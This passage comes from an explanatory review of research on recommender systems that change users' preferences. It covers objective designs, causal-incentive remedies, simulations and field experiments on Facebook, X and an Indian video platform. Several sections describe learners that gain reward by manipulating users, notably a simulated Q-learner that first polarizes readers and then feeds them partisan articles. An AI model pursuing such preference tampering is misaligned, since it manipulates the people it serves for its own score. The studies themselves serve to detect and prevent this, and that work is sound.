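The conflict is reversed for the man who comes to believe conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but each later exposure is worth +100 by the preferences he then acquires. If a system maximizes the sum of his evaluations, each based on his preferences at the time, its best policy is to influence him when the horizon is three steps or longer. A recommender trained on cumulative engagement has roughly this objective.

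Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the change makes possible a higher long-run average reward than the person could get without it, a system that optimizes over a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the change.

Including θ in the description of the world does not determine whose evaluation should count. The rewards don't determine it either, because the same rewards as in the conspiracy example could equally describe a child who hates music lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer.

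| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that wins approval can succeed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
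| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unaltered | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
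| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward is an incomplete safeguard. It scores outcomes by the preferences a person starts with, so later changes of mind don't add reward. But if the man already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep supplying them and to win him back if he stops believing. Derek originally wants to be a poet, so the objective makes him one and keeps him one, even though becoming a poet makes him hate it.

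The last objective accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This avoids harm by any version's standard, but the versions may disagree about whether the system should act. For example, Derek's two selves disagree about whether to encourage him at all.

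All eight objectives either permitted undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in use. They also assume that the designer knows every possible reward function and how each action changes the person. A real designer would have to estimate both from behaviour.

### Taking the reward away from influence

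Before this comparison, other researchers had tried to remove the incentive by changing what the system is scored on. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that the incentive exists only if the content influences the user's opinion and the changed opinion affects the system's score. A designer can do little about the first condition, since almost anything people read may influence them, but can remove the second.

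Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a test. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A system can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its score. In an ordinary recommender the chain is

recommendation → user's opinion → clicks.

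Their remedy is to reward the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinion then has no effect on the reward. In the worked example, the model would keep predicting 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B no matter how often the user had seen B, so even a long-horizon learner would show A.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked. If its predictions include the effect of earlier posts, the incentive comes back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers commonly fit such models to past click data instead, which reflect how people respond to recommendations. If people had responded differently, the fitted model would be different, and so would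 the recommender trained on it. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people, even though the original diagram appears to rule this out. The paper concludes that the diagram alone can't establish that such a system is safe, because it leaves out how engineers obtained the click model.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's 2022 method generalizes the remedy. They call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and if deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs might be an example. Let Z be the delicate state, and let U be the total reward. An ordinary learner chooses the action a that maximizes

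U(a, Z under a).

A learner with a path-specific objective maximizes

U(a, Z under a default action).

The score therefore includes every effect of a recommendation except those that result from a change in the user's preferences. The designer can supply the default by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how preferences normally evolve, or holding preferences at their current values.

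Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, the robot takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person stayed put. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender trained this way would adapt to tastes that had changed for reasons other than its own influence, so it need not lock in the user's original preferences. It would also serve any tastes that it had changed by accident.

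In their simulation, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The method is harder to apply to real people because, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity the learner is supposed to maximize. That quantity combines the direct effects of one recommendation with the preferences the user would have had after a different one, and no user can experience both. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing departures from "natural" preference shifts, but this also requires estimating a counterfactual, the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

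Even a perfect path-specific objective would not prevent the kind of change reallyeli describes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the content a person currently finds most interesting may also radicalize them. The system would then recommend it for its immediate appeal, and the person would change anyway. Their method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence them is unlikely to do so harmfully, and they found no general way to prove this stability.

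### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Removing the incentive also treats all induced changes alike, whether or not people want them. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin object to this in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that helped him acquire the taste would change his preferences in a way he welcomed. Someone else may enjoy a certain kind of film and wish they did not. The causal chain from recommendation to changed taste could be the same whether or not the person welcomes the change, so causal analysis can't identify which changes are welcome. To do that, a designer needs to know people's preferences about their own preferences.

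People also care how a change comes about. Ashton and Franklin note that most people welcome changes that come through their own pursuit of knowledge or experience, whereas manipulation happens without their permission. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, for instance that they like 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference.

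The objection is strongest for systems whose purpose is to change people, such as tutors and health coaches. If such a system gets no credit for improving a user's preferences, it has no incentive to pursue the change the user came for. The objection is weaker for an ordinary feed because, as Krueger and colleagues observe, a system with no incentive to change preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Someone using a feed with a path-specific objective could still encounter a good argument and change their mind.

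Learning what people want to want is difficult. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, so a recommender that relies on these signals will fail by design to respect those desires. Ashton and Franklin's proposal therefore requires information that engagement data don't reliably contain. They concede that a recommender might get around their proposal by changing people's meta-preferences first. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, though a chronic illness, for example, can change them. They leave open how easily a recommender could do so.

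Carroll and colleagues accept that their framework expresses meta-preferences only indirectly. A fuller version would let people evaluate the change from one reward function to another, as well as the events before and after it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up this idea by treating meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while trying to improve someone's well-being. They criticize Pareto unambiguous desirability because inaction always satisfies it, so in realistic cases a system that followed it would probably do nothing. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, but should be kept within acceptable bounds.

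They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. One of their limits concerns conflict between these layers. If D measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do at a given moment, the total over time must stay below a tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε.

A feed that satisfied someone's wish for distraction every evening while undermining their commitment to study would use up this allowance. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went when they look back at the end. Kanwal and Tran also limit how far the system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs.

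The limit on shifts is essential because reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences. Without the limit, the system that turned a man into a contented conspiracy theorist would count as acceptable. Kanwal and Tran present their formulation as a sketch. They leave open how to measure the layers and how much conflict or influence to tolerate.

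## What simulations with artificial users show

In a simulation, the researcher represents each user's preferences as numbers and sets a rule for how they change. The researcher can then check whether a system trained only on clicks or accuracy changes those preferences, which isn't possible with a real platform's logs. The simulations behind Russell's argument mostly date from 2019 to 2022, and later ones give the artificial users more ways to respond.

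### Which training procedures find the incentive

Krueger and colleagues started with two tests that contain no people. Each test has an intended way to do well and a second way that works only by changing later data. The tests are simple enough that if the incentive to use the second way is revealed to a learner, the learner should pursue it.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers every round. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But whenever the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25 and lowers the error on the first from 1 to 0 a round later. A program that keeps making this forecast has a total error of about 1.25 per round instead of 2.

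The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means training has rewarded an effect on the future.

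Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed. Each one still trained on immediate results, but the selection step favoured those that benefited from their own earlier moves.

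Some populations failed even when selection considered only a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in the better situation, and training can wrongly credit the present move for that situation. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, made this mistake without any selection step. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, despite a discount factor of 0. This happened only with a contrived start that included one invented memory of a bad result from defecting; otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

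Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next round for a competitor and gains no advantage in selection. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

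The remedy did not work in their simulated news recommender, which has ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round the system puts one article at the top, and a reader clicks according to their interests. Readers of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in the article's topic also rises, whether or not they click. A small neural network learns to predict the clicks.

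Readers changed under ordinary training too, because the simulation's rules guarantee it. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed interests more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred rounds. Among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above about 60%, and it caused less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. Context swapping did little to limit the change, probably because the copies of the environment soon contained different readers, so a learner that suited one copy no longer suited the next.

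Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a long-horizon learner directly. Their system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked on. The five training users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Showing a partisan user an article from the other side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

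The system used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 and learned a three-phase policy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles and identified which the user preferred. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user was now much more likely to click on. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The centrist, whom the rule leaves unchanged, mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with users who were not part of the training. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, meaning that the system makes recommendations that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

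Whether the learner would tamper with the strongly left-wing user's preferences depends on how much each right-wing article raises the chance of a left-wing click. This user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If each right-wing article multiplied the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, seven of them would bring it to the ceiling, and using the remaining 23 recommendations for left-wing articles would bring the total to about 18 clicks. But if each right-wing article raised that chance by less than about 2.6%, showing even one would lose clicks, and the best policy would be to show only left-wing articles.

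Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. The rule earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because repeated training runs still converged on tampering when a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that tampering gained little over a crude alternative, though the comparison is imperfect because the rule's random phase polarizes users by accident. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The simulation therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in this environment, but not whether the approximate methods that large platforms use would learn it from noisy data.

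A system can also move opinions because its operator wants it to. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave reinforcement learners rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a warning about future use and does not claim that it happens now or is yet possible.

### Drift that no learner seeks

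Simulated users can also drift far when the system has no incentive to change them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) separated two processes that people often confuse. They define a filter bubble as the system's narrow selection of content, and an echo chamber as the strengthening of a user's interest through repeated exposure. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests move arbitrarily far from where they began.

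They prove that this happens under mild conditions. Roughly, these are that an interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, that one below it always has a chance of falling further, and that the system keeps showing the item. In their simulation, a click raises the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The user's interest determines the chance of a click. If the step is 0.01 and the user's interest starts at 1, which means a 73% chance of clicking, then after 100 showings the interest will have risen to about 1.55 on average, and the chance of a click to about 83%. An interest that starts below zero tends to fall.

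Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders on a pool of 100 items, showing five at a time for 5,000 rounds. The user's interests drifted fastest under a recommender that was given the items that would change them most quickly and always showed those. Drift was second fastest under one that was given the user's exact current interests and showed the favourites. It was slower under two standard learning methods that balance familiar items against untried ones, and slowest under random selection. Under every recommender except random selection, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items.

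The second of these systems does what a good recommender without foresight is supposed to do, and its accuracy speeds up the drift. A little noise in its predictions made the drift faster, because the system came across items that reinforced themselves more strongly than those it first favoured, but larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The best remedies were continual exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system need not show any item indefinitely. Even these did not stop the drift under the two systems with perfect knowledge.

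Users in this model have no way to resist, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who do. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their neighbours' current opinions and the recommended content. If the user doesn't click, the average excludes the recommended content. A reactive user checks how far their opinion has moved and, whenever the distance reaches a set tolerance, cuts their chance of clicking by a fixed proportion.

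Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would move such a user beyond the tolerance, the user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The platform then no longer influences the user directly, but it can still do so through other people. For example, suppose everyone starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.1 for neighbours and 0.5 for the recommendation. People who always click end up at about 0.11. A single reactive user among them ends up at about −0.78, having moved about 0.22 because of other people's clicks.

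Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the user values the content compared with keeping their opinion. The recovery, however, is an assumption of the model. The user's original opinion always influences their current one, so any change caused by the feed fades once the user stops clicking. In Jiang and colleagues' model, nothing draws users back to their original interests, so an interest that has grown stays at its new level until the item appears again.

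### Estimating the drift before deployment

In all the simulations so far, the researchers wrote the rule for preference change themselves. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to learn the rule from the records a platform would have of what each user saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A choice model then converts those preferences into a probability for each item on offer. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices users actually made.

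The network can then forecast how a user's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. It estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender selects a feed, and the choice model picks an item at random according to its probabilities. The program adds the feed and the choice to the history and repeats these steps. The forecast is the average of many such runs.

To judge the forecast, Carroll and colleagues needed a standard of comparison. Ideally this would be how a person's preferences would develop if they could see all content and had full control over their own development. As no such data exist, they fell back on natural preference shifts, the changes that would occur under a random recommender. Items and preferences are directions on a circle, and the value of an item is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the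 opposite. The distance from the natural shifts is

D = the sum over all steps t of E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · nₜ],

where xₜ is the item the user chose under the tested recommender, uₜ is their preference at the time, and nₜ is the preference they would have had under the random one. Suppose a user's preference has moved to 270° and they choose an item at exactly 270°. The item is worth 1 to them. If their natural preference would have been at 80°, it would have been worth about −0.98, so this step adds 1.98 to the distance.

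Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users tend to adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see. They choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80° or, especially, 270°, so a recommender gets more reward from users with those preferences. The users began around 130°. Under random recommendations, most drifted towards 80°, whereas the long-horizon recommender drove them to 270°. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. A third recommender, also long-horizon, received a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. The scores below show the total value of the chosen items, judged by each set of preferences.

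| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% lower than the myopic one, which scored 40% lower than the penalized one. The first comparison is more informative because neither of those systems was trained to maximize the sum. The penalized recommender was, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked. Its score by present preferences, which represents engagement, was about 30% lower than that of the unpenalized long-horizon system, a loss that a company would notice.

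These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalized one still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated the harm, so a platform that relied on a fixed safety threshold could have approved the unpenalized one.

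Applying the method to real people would be harder. It requires a model of how users choose, and the forecasts got worse as the assumed model moved further from the true one. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, so accurate predictions of clicks don't prove that the estimated preferences are right. Random content isn't a neutral baseline either, because it also shifted the simulated users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that some real settings may not have this property.

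### How much depends on the artificial users

The models disagree about basic human reactions. Suppose a left-wing user sees a right-wing article and does not click on it.

| Simulation | What happens to the user |
|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interest in right-wing articles rises, and other interests shrink in proportion |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | The chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises |
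| Jiang and colleagues | Interest in the article falls, if it is one that clicks reinforce |
| Carroll and colleagues | The user always picks something, but a feed full of such articles draws their preferences towards them |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | The article has no direct effect, and the user's original opinion and neighbours determine the next one |

These rules can't all be true of the same person and the same article, and the best policy depends on which one is true. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, the polarizing phase that Kasirzadeh and Evans found would backfire, because it would make left-wing users like right-wing articles more. In each simulation, preferences change because the designer wrote a rule that changes them, so the results show what a learner would do if people changed in that way but aren't evidence that people do.

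Some of the rules are loosely based on empirical findings. Kasirzadeh and Evans based theirs on an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the assumption that each opposing article makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side. Krueger and colleagues appealed to the illusory truth effect, in which people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before. This effect is a change in belief, but their simulation represents it as a growing interest in the topic.

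The findings about learners depend less on these rules, because Krueger and colleagues' two tests involve no psychology. An engineer could run the same tests on a real training procedure, but whether that procedure would change people still depends on how they respond.

Newer simulators are designed to have more realistic users. *Mirroring Users* (2025) describes a language model that receives a user's profile, history and a list of items, and gives the probability that the user will interact with each item. The model is trained to match the choices of real users. This is better than inventing click rates, but a model that matches users' choices from today's list may not predict how that list will affect their choices next month. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes simulations as valuable for revealing long-term dynamics that short evaluations miss, but notes that modelling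 choices critically shape the results. Two simulators could fit the same logs equally well and still give different predictions about the effects of another year of recommendations. One way to choose between them would be to use each to predict the effect of a change to real people's feeds, then test the predictions by making that change for a randomly chosen group.

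## Experiments that switch feed algorithms on or off

In field experiments, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen people on a real platform and later compare them with people whose feeds stayed the same. Three of the largest took place on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, on X in 2023, and on an Indian platform similar to TikTok in 2023. In all three, researchers took an algorithm away from people who were used to it, and none of the experiments found that this changed their political opinions. In the X experiment, researchers also turned the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and some of their opinions changed.

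### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. In August 2020, American adults saw invitations to join the study at the top of their feeds. Those who accepted agreed to complete five surveys and share records of their activity on the platform. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the two feeds from 24 September to 23 December. About 23,000 Facebook users took part. The study was part of a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. The collaboration also tested feeds without reshared posts and feeds with fewer like-minded sources.

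People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. They also liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Users also saw different content. On Facebook, the share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Moderate and mixed sources made up the difference. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes that rise to the loss of Meta's algorithm, which normally demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

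None of this had a significant effect on the attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured, including disagreement over political issues and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other). Political knowledge and voter turnout did not change significantly either.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's interpretation of the results in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). He wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization or meaningfully affect political attitudes. Andrew Guess was more cautious. He told Princeton SPIA (2023) that ranking shapes what people encounter and how they engage with it, but added that "we find limited evidence that these effects impacted people's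 political attitudes".

Limited evidence of an effect doesn't show that there is none. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham argues that Meta's experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization in the United States. He estimates that a month and a half with a different Facebook feed changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of answers between people. Nationwide, affective polarization has grown by 1.1 SD, but an effect of 0.03 SD every month and a half would reach that in less than five years if it kept accumulating. Cunningham doubts that social media had so large an effect, but for reasons other than these experiments.

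Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may have been too short, and pointed out that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm was shaping. Similarly, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that its experiment could not capture how ranking changes what users post. If the algorithm rewards outrage and people respond by writing more of it, a few thousand readers with a chronological feed will still see it. *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, whose writers include a former Facebook employee, considers this effect on posting perhaps the strongest criticism of social media and argues that Meta's studies do not directly address it.

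### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

The algorithm changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") changes to Facebook's news feed around the 2020 election, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These changes altered the comparison group's feed, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

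Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate Meta dataset, which counts views of links to more than a thousand news sources. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop, and the same reduction applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

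This correction is probably too large, because the drop began on election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content using ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post from users with two or more reports against them.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the system changed during the experiment. The exact timing and effects of most of the changes are still not public. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues more broadly that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and that this omission raises doubts about the reliability of the data and about industry control over such research.

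The criticism most weakens the finding that Facebook's algorithm reduces exposure to misinformation, and affects the finding about attitudes less directly. The comparison group had an unusually restrained version of the algorithm, so the ordinary version might have changed attitudes more. But the two groups had similar attitudes even though their feeds still differed considerably in political mix and incivility. The X experiment, held in a year without a presidential election, also found that switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes.

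### Switching the algorithm on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that includes posts from accounts they do not follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of accounts they do. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, about 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed, the default. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

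The design produced four groups. The table gives each group's average answers on three subjects: whether they prioritized issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime; whether they found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable; and whether they had a negative view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
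|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved all three answers in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question about policies and current events into a single index, which shifted by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the opinion distribution to about the 55th percentile. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change partisanship or affective polarization.

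The confidence interval is wide because only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views staying much the same, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The index changed by 0.017 SD, if anything in the conservative direction. This estimate is more precise than the one for switching the algorithm on because it rests on about three times as many people. The published figures imply a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which is narrow enough to rule out a full reversal of 0.12 SD.

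In the table, the three groups that used the algorithm before or during the experiment gave similar answers, while the group that kept the chronological feed answered differently. A lasting effect that appears within seven weeks would produce this pattern. However, the experiment randomized only who switched feeds. People had chosen their original feed, so comparing the top two rows with the bottom two is not a randomized comparison.

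People who started with the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two samples to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not rule out unmeasured differences. Someone with a strong desire for control, for instance, might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one. Many of these people had presumably used the algorithmic feed before, because it was the default. If its effects were permanent, it is odd that another seven weeks would affect them.

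### New opinions or newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, algorithmic and chronological. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 22% in the chronological ones, while news organizations wrote 11% and 27%. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts from 15% to 17% and the share of liberal posts from 32% to 33%.

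The algorithm shows users accounts they do not follow, and some users then follow those accounts. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched users were also more likely to follow political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the entire difference. Switching had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

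The chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a user follows, so those posts keep arriving after the user switches the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed similar accounts, and they did not unfollow them when they moved to the chronological feed.

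This mechanism could sustain a change in opinion without any lasting change in preferences. The two groups had read different posts for seven weeks and were still using their assigned feeds when they answered the questions, so different answers may reflect different information and need not mean different preferences. A person who reads about crime every morning may give it a higher priority because they now believe it is rising. Opinions on the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine also depend heavily on what people believe the facts are. Party loyalty and feelings about the parties, which are probably more settled, did not change.

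The decision to follow an activist is also hard to interpret. A conservative user who had never heard of the account might have followed it as soon as it appeared, in which case the algorithm revealed a preference the user already had. Or the user might have acquired a taste for such posts after seeing them for weeks. Either way, the list of followed accounts would look the same. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and independents, which fits the first explanation somewhat better but does not rule out the second. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the effects seemed to come from engagement and the amplification of content rather than direct ideological persuasion.

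Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again, so the evidence that it changes opinions and the evidence that removing it doesn't change them back come from different people. In a further stage, the researchers could return everyone to a chronological feed and ask half of the group newly switched to the algorithm to unfollow the accounts they had added. If the new opinions faded only in that half, continuing exposure had been sustaining them. If they lasted equally well in both halves, the people themselves had probably changed.

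Experiments in which people leave a platform come closer to this test, because they remove both the algorithm and the accounts people follow. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that a month away from Facebook in 2018 lowered an overall measure of political polarization by 0.16 SD, so some of that polarization depended on continued use of Facebook. A later experiment during the 2020 campaign found that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold set in advance. These results can't isolate the role of followed accounts, because leaving a platform also removes friends, groups and news. They fit the idea that switching off an algorithm has little effect while the accounts it led people to follow remain.

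### Random content on an Indian platform

Followed accounts can't preserve the old feed in this way on a platform where people rarely follow one another. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studies one such platform, identified by the pseudonym TipTop. It has about 200 million monthly users, many of whom use it to find greetings, devotional messages and other posts to forward on WhatsApp. In February 2023 the platform gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random content, while a control group of about 6 million kept the personalized one. Unlike the participants in the other two experiments, these users did not know they were taking part, so they had no reason to change their behavior for the researchers.

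TipTop normally represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and ranks posts by how well they match those tastes. For the treated users, it replaced those lists with random numbers close to the average. Their feeds then resembled a mixture of what everyone else was seeing, regardless of what they had liked before. As a result, people who had been seeing a lot of hateful content saw less, and those who had been seeing very little saw more.

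Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version over the first month. The main outcomes concern "toxic" posts, defined as those that scored above 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale of a Google tool that detects abusive language. Most of the toxic posts about politics attacked Muslims. The table compares treated users with similar users in the control group.

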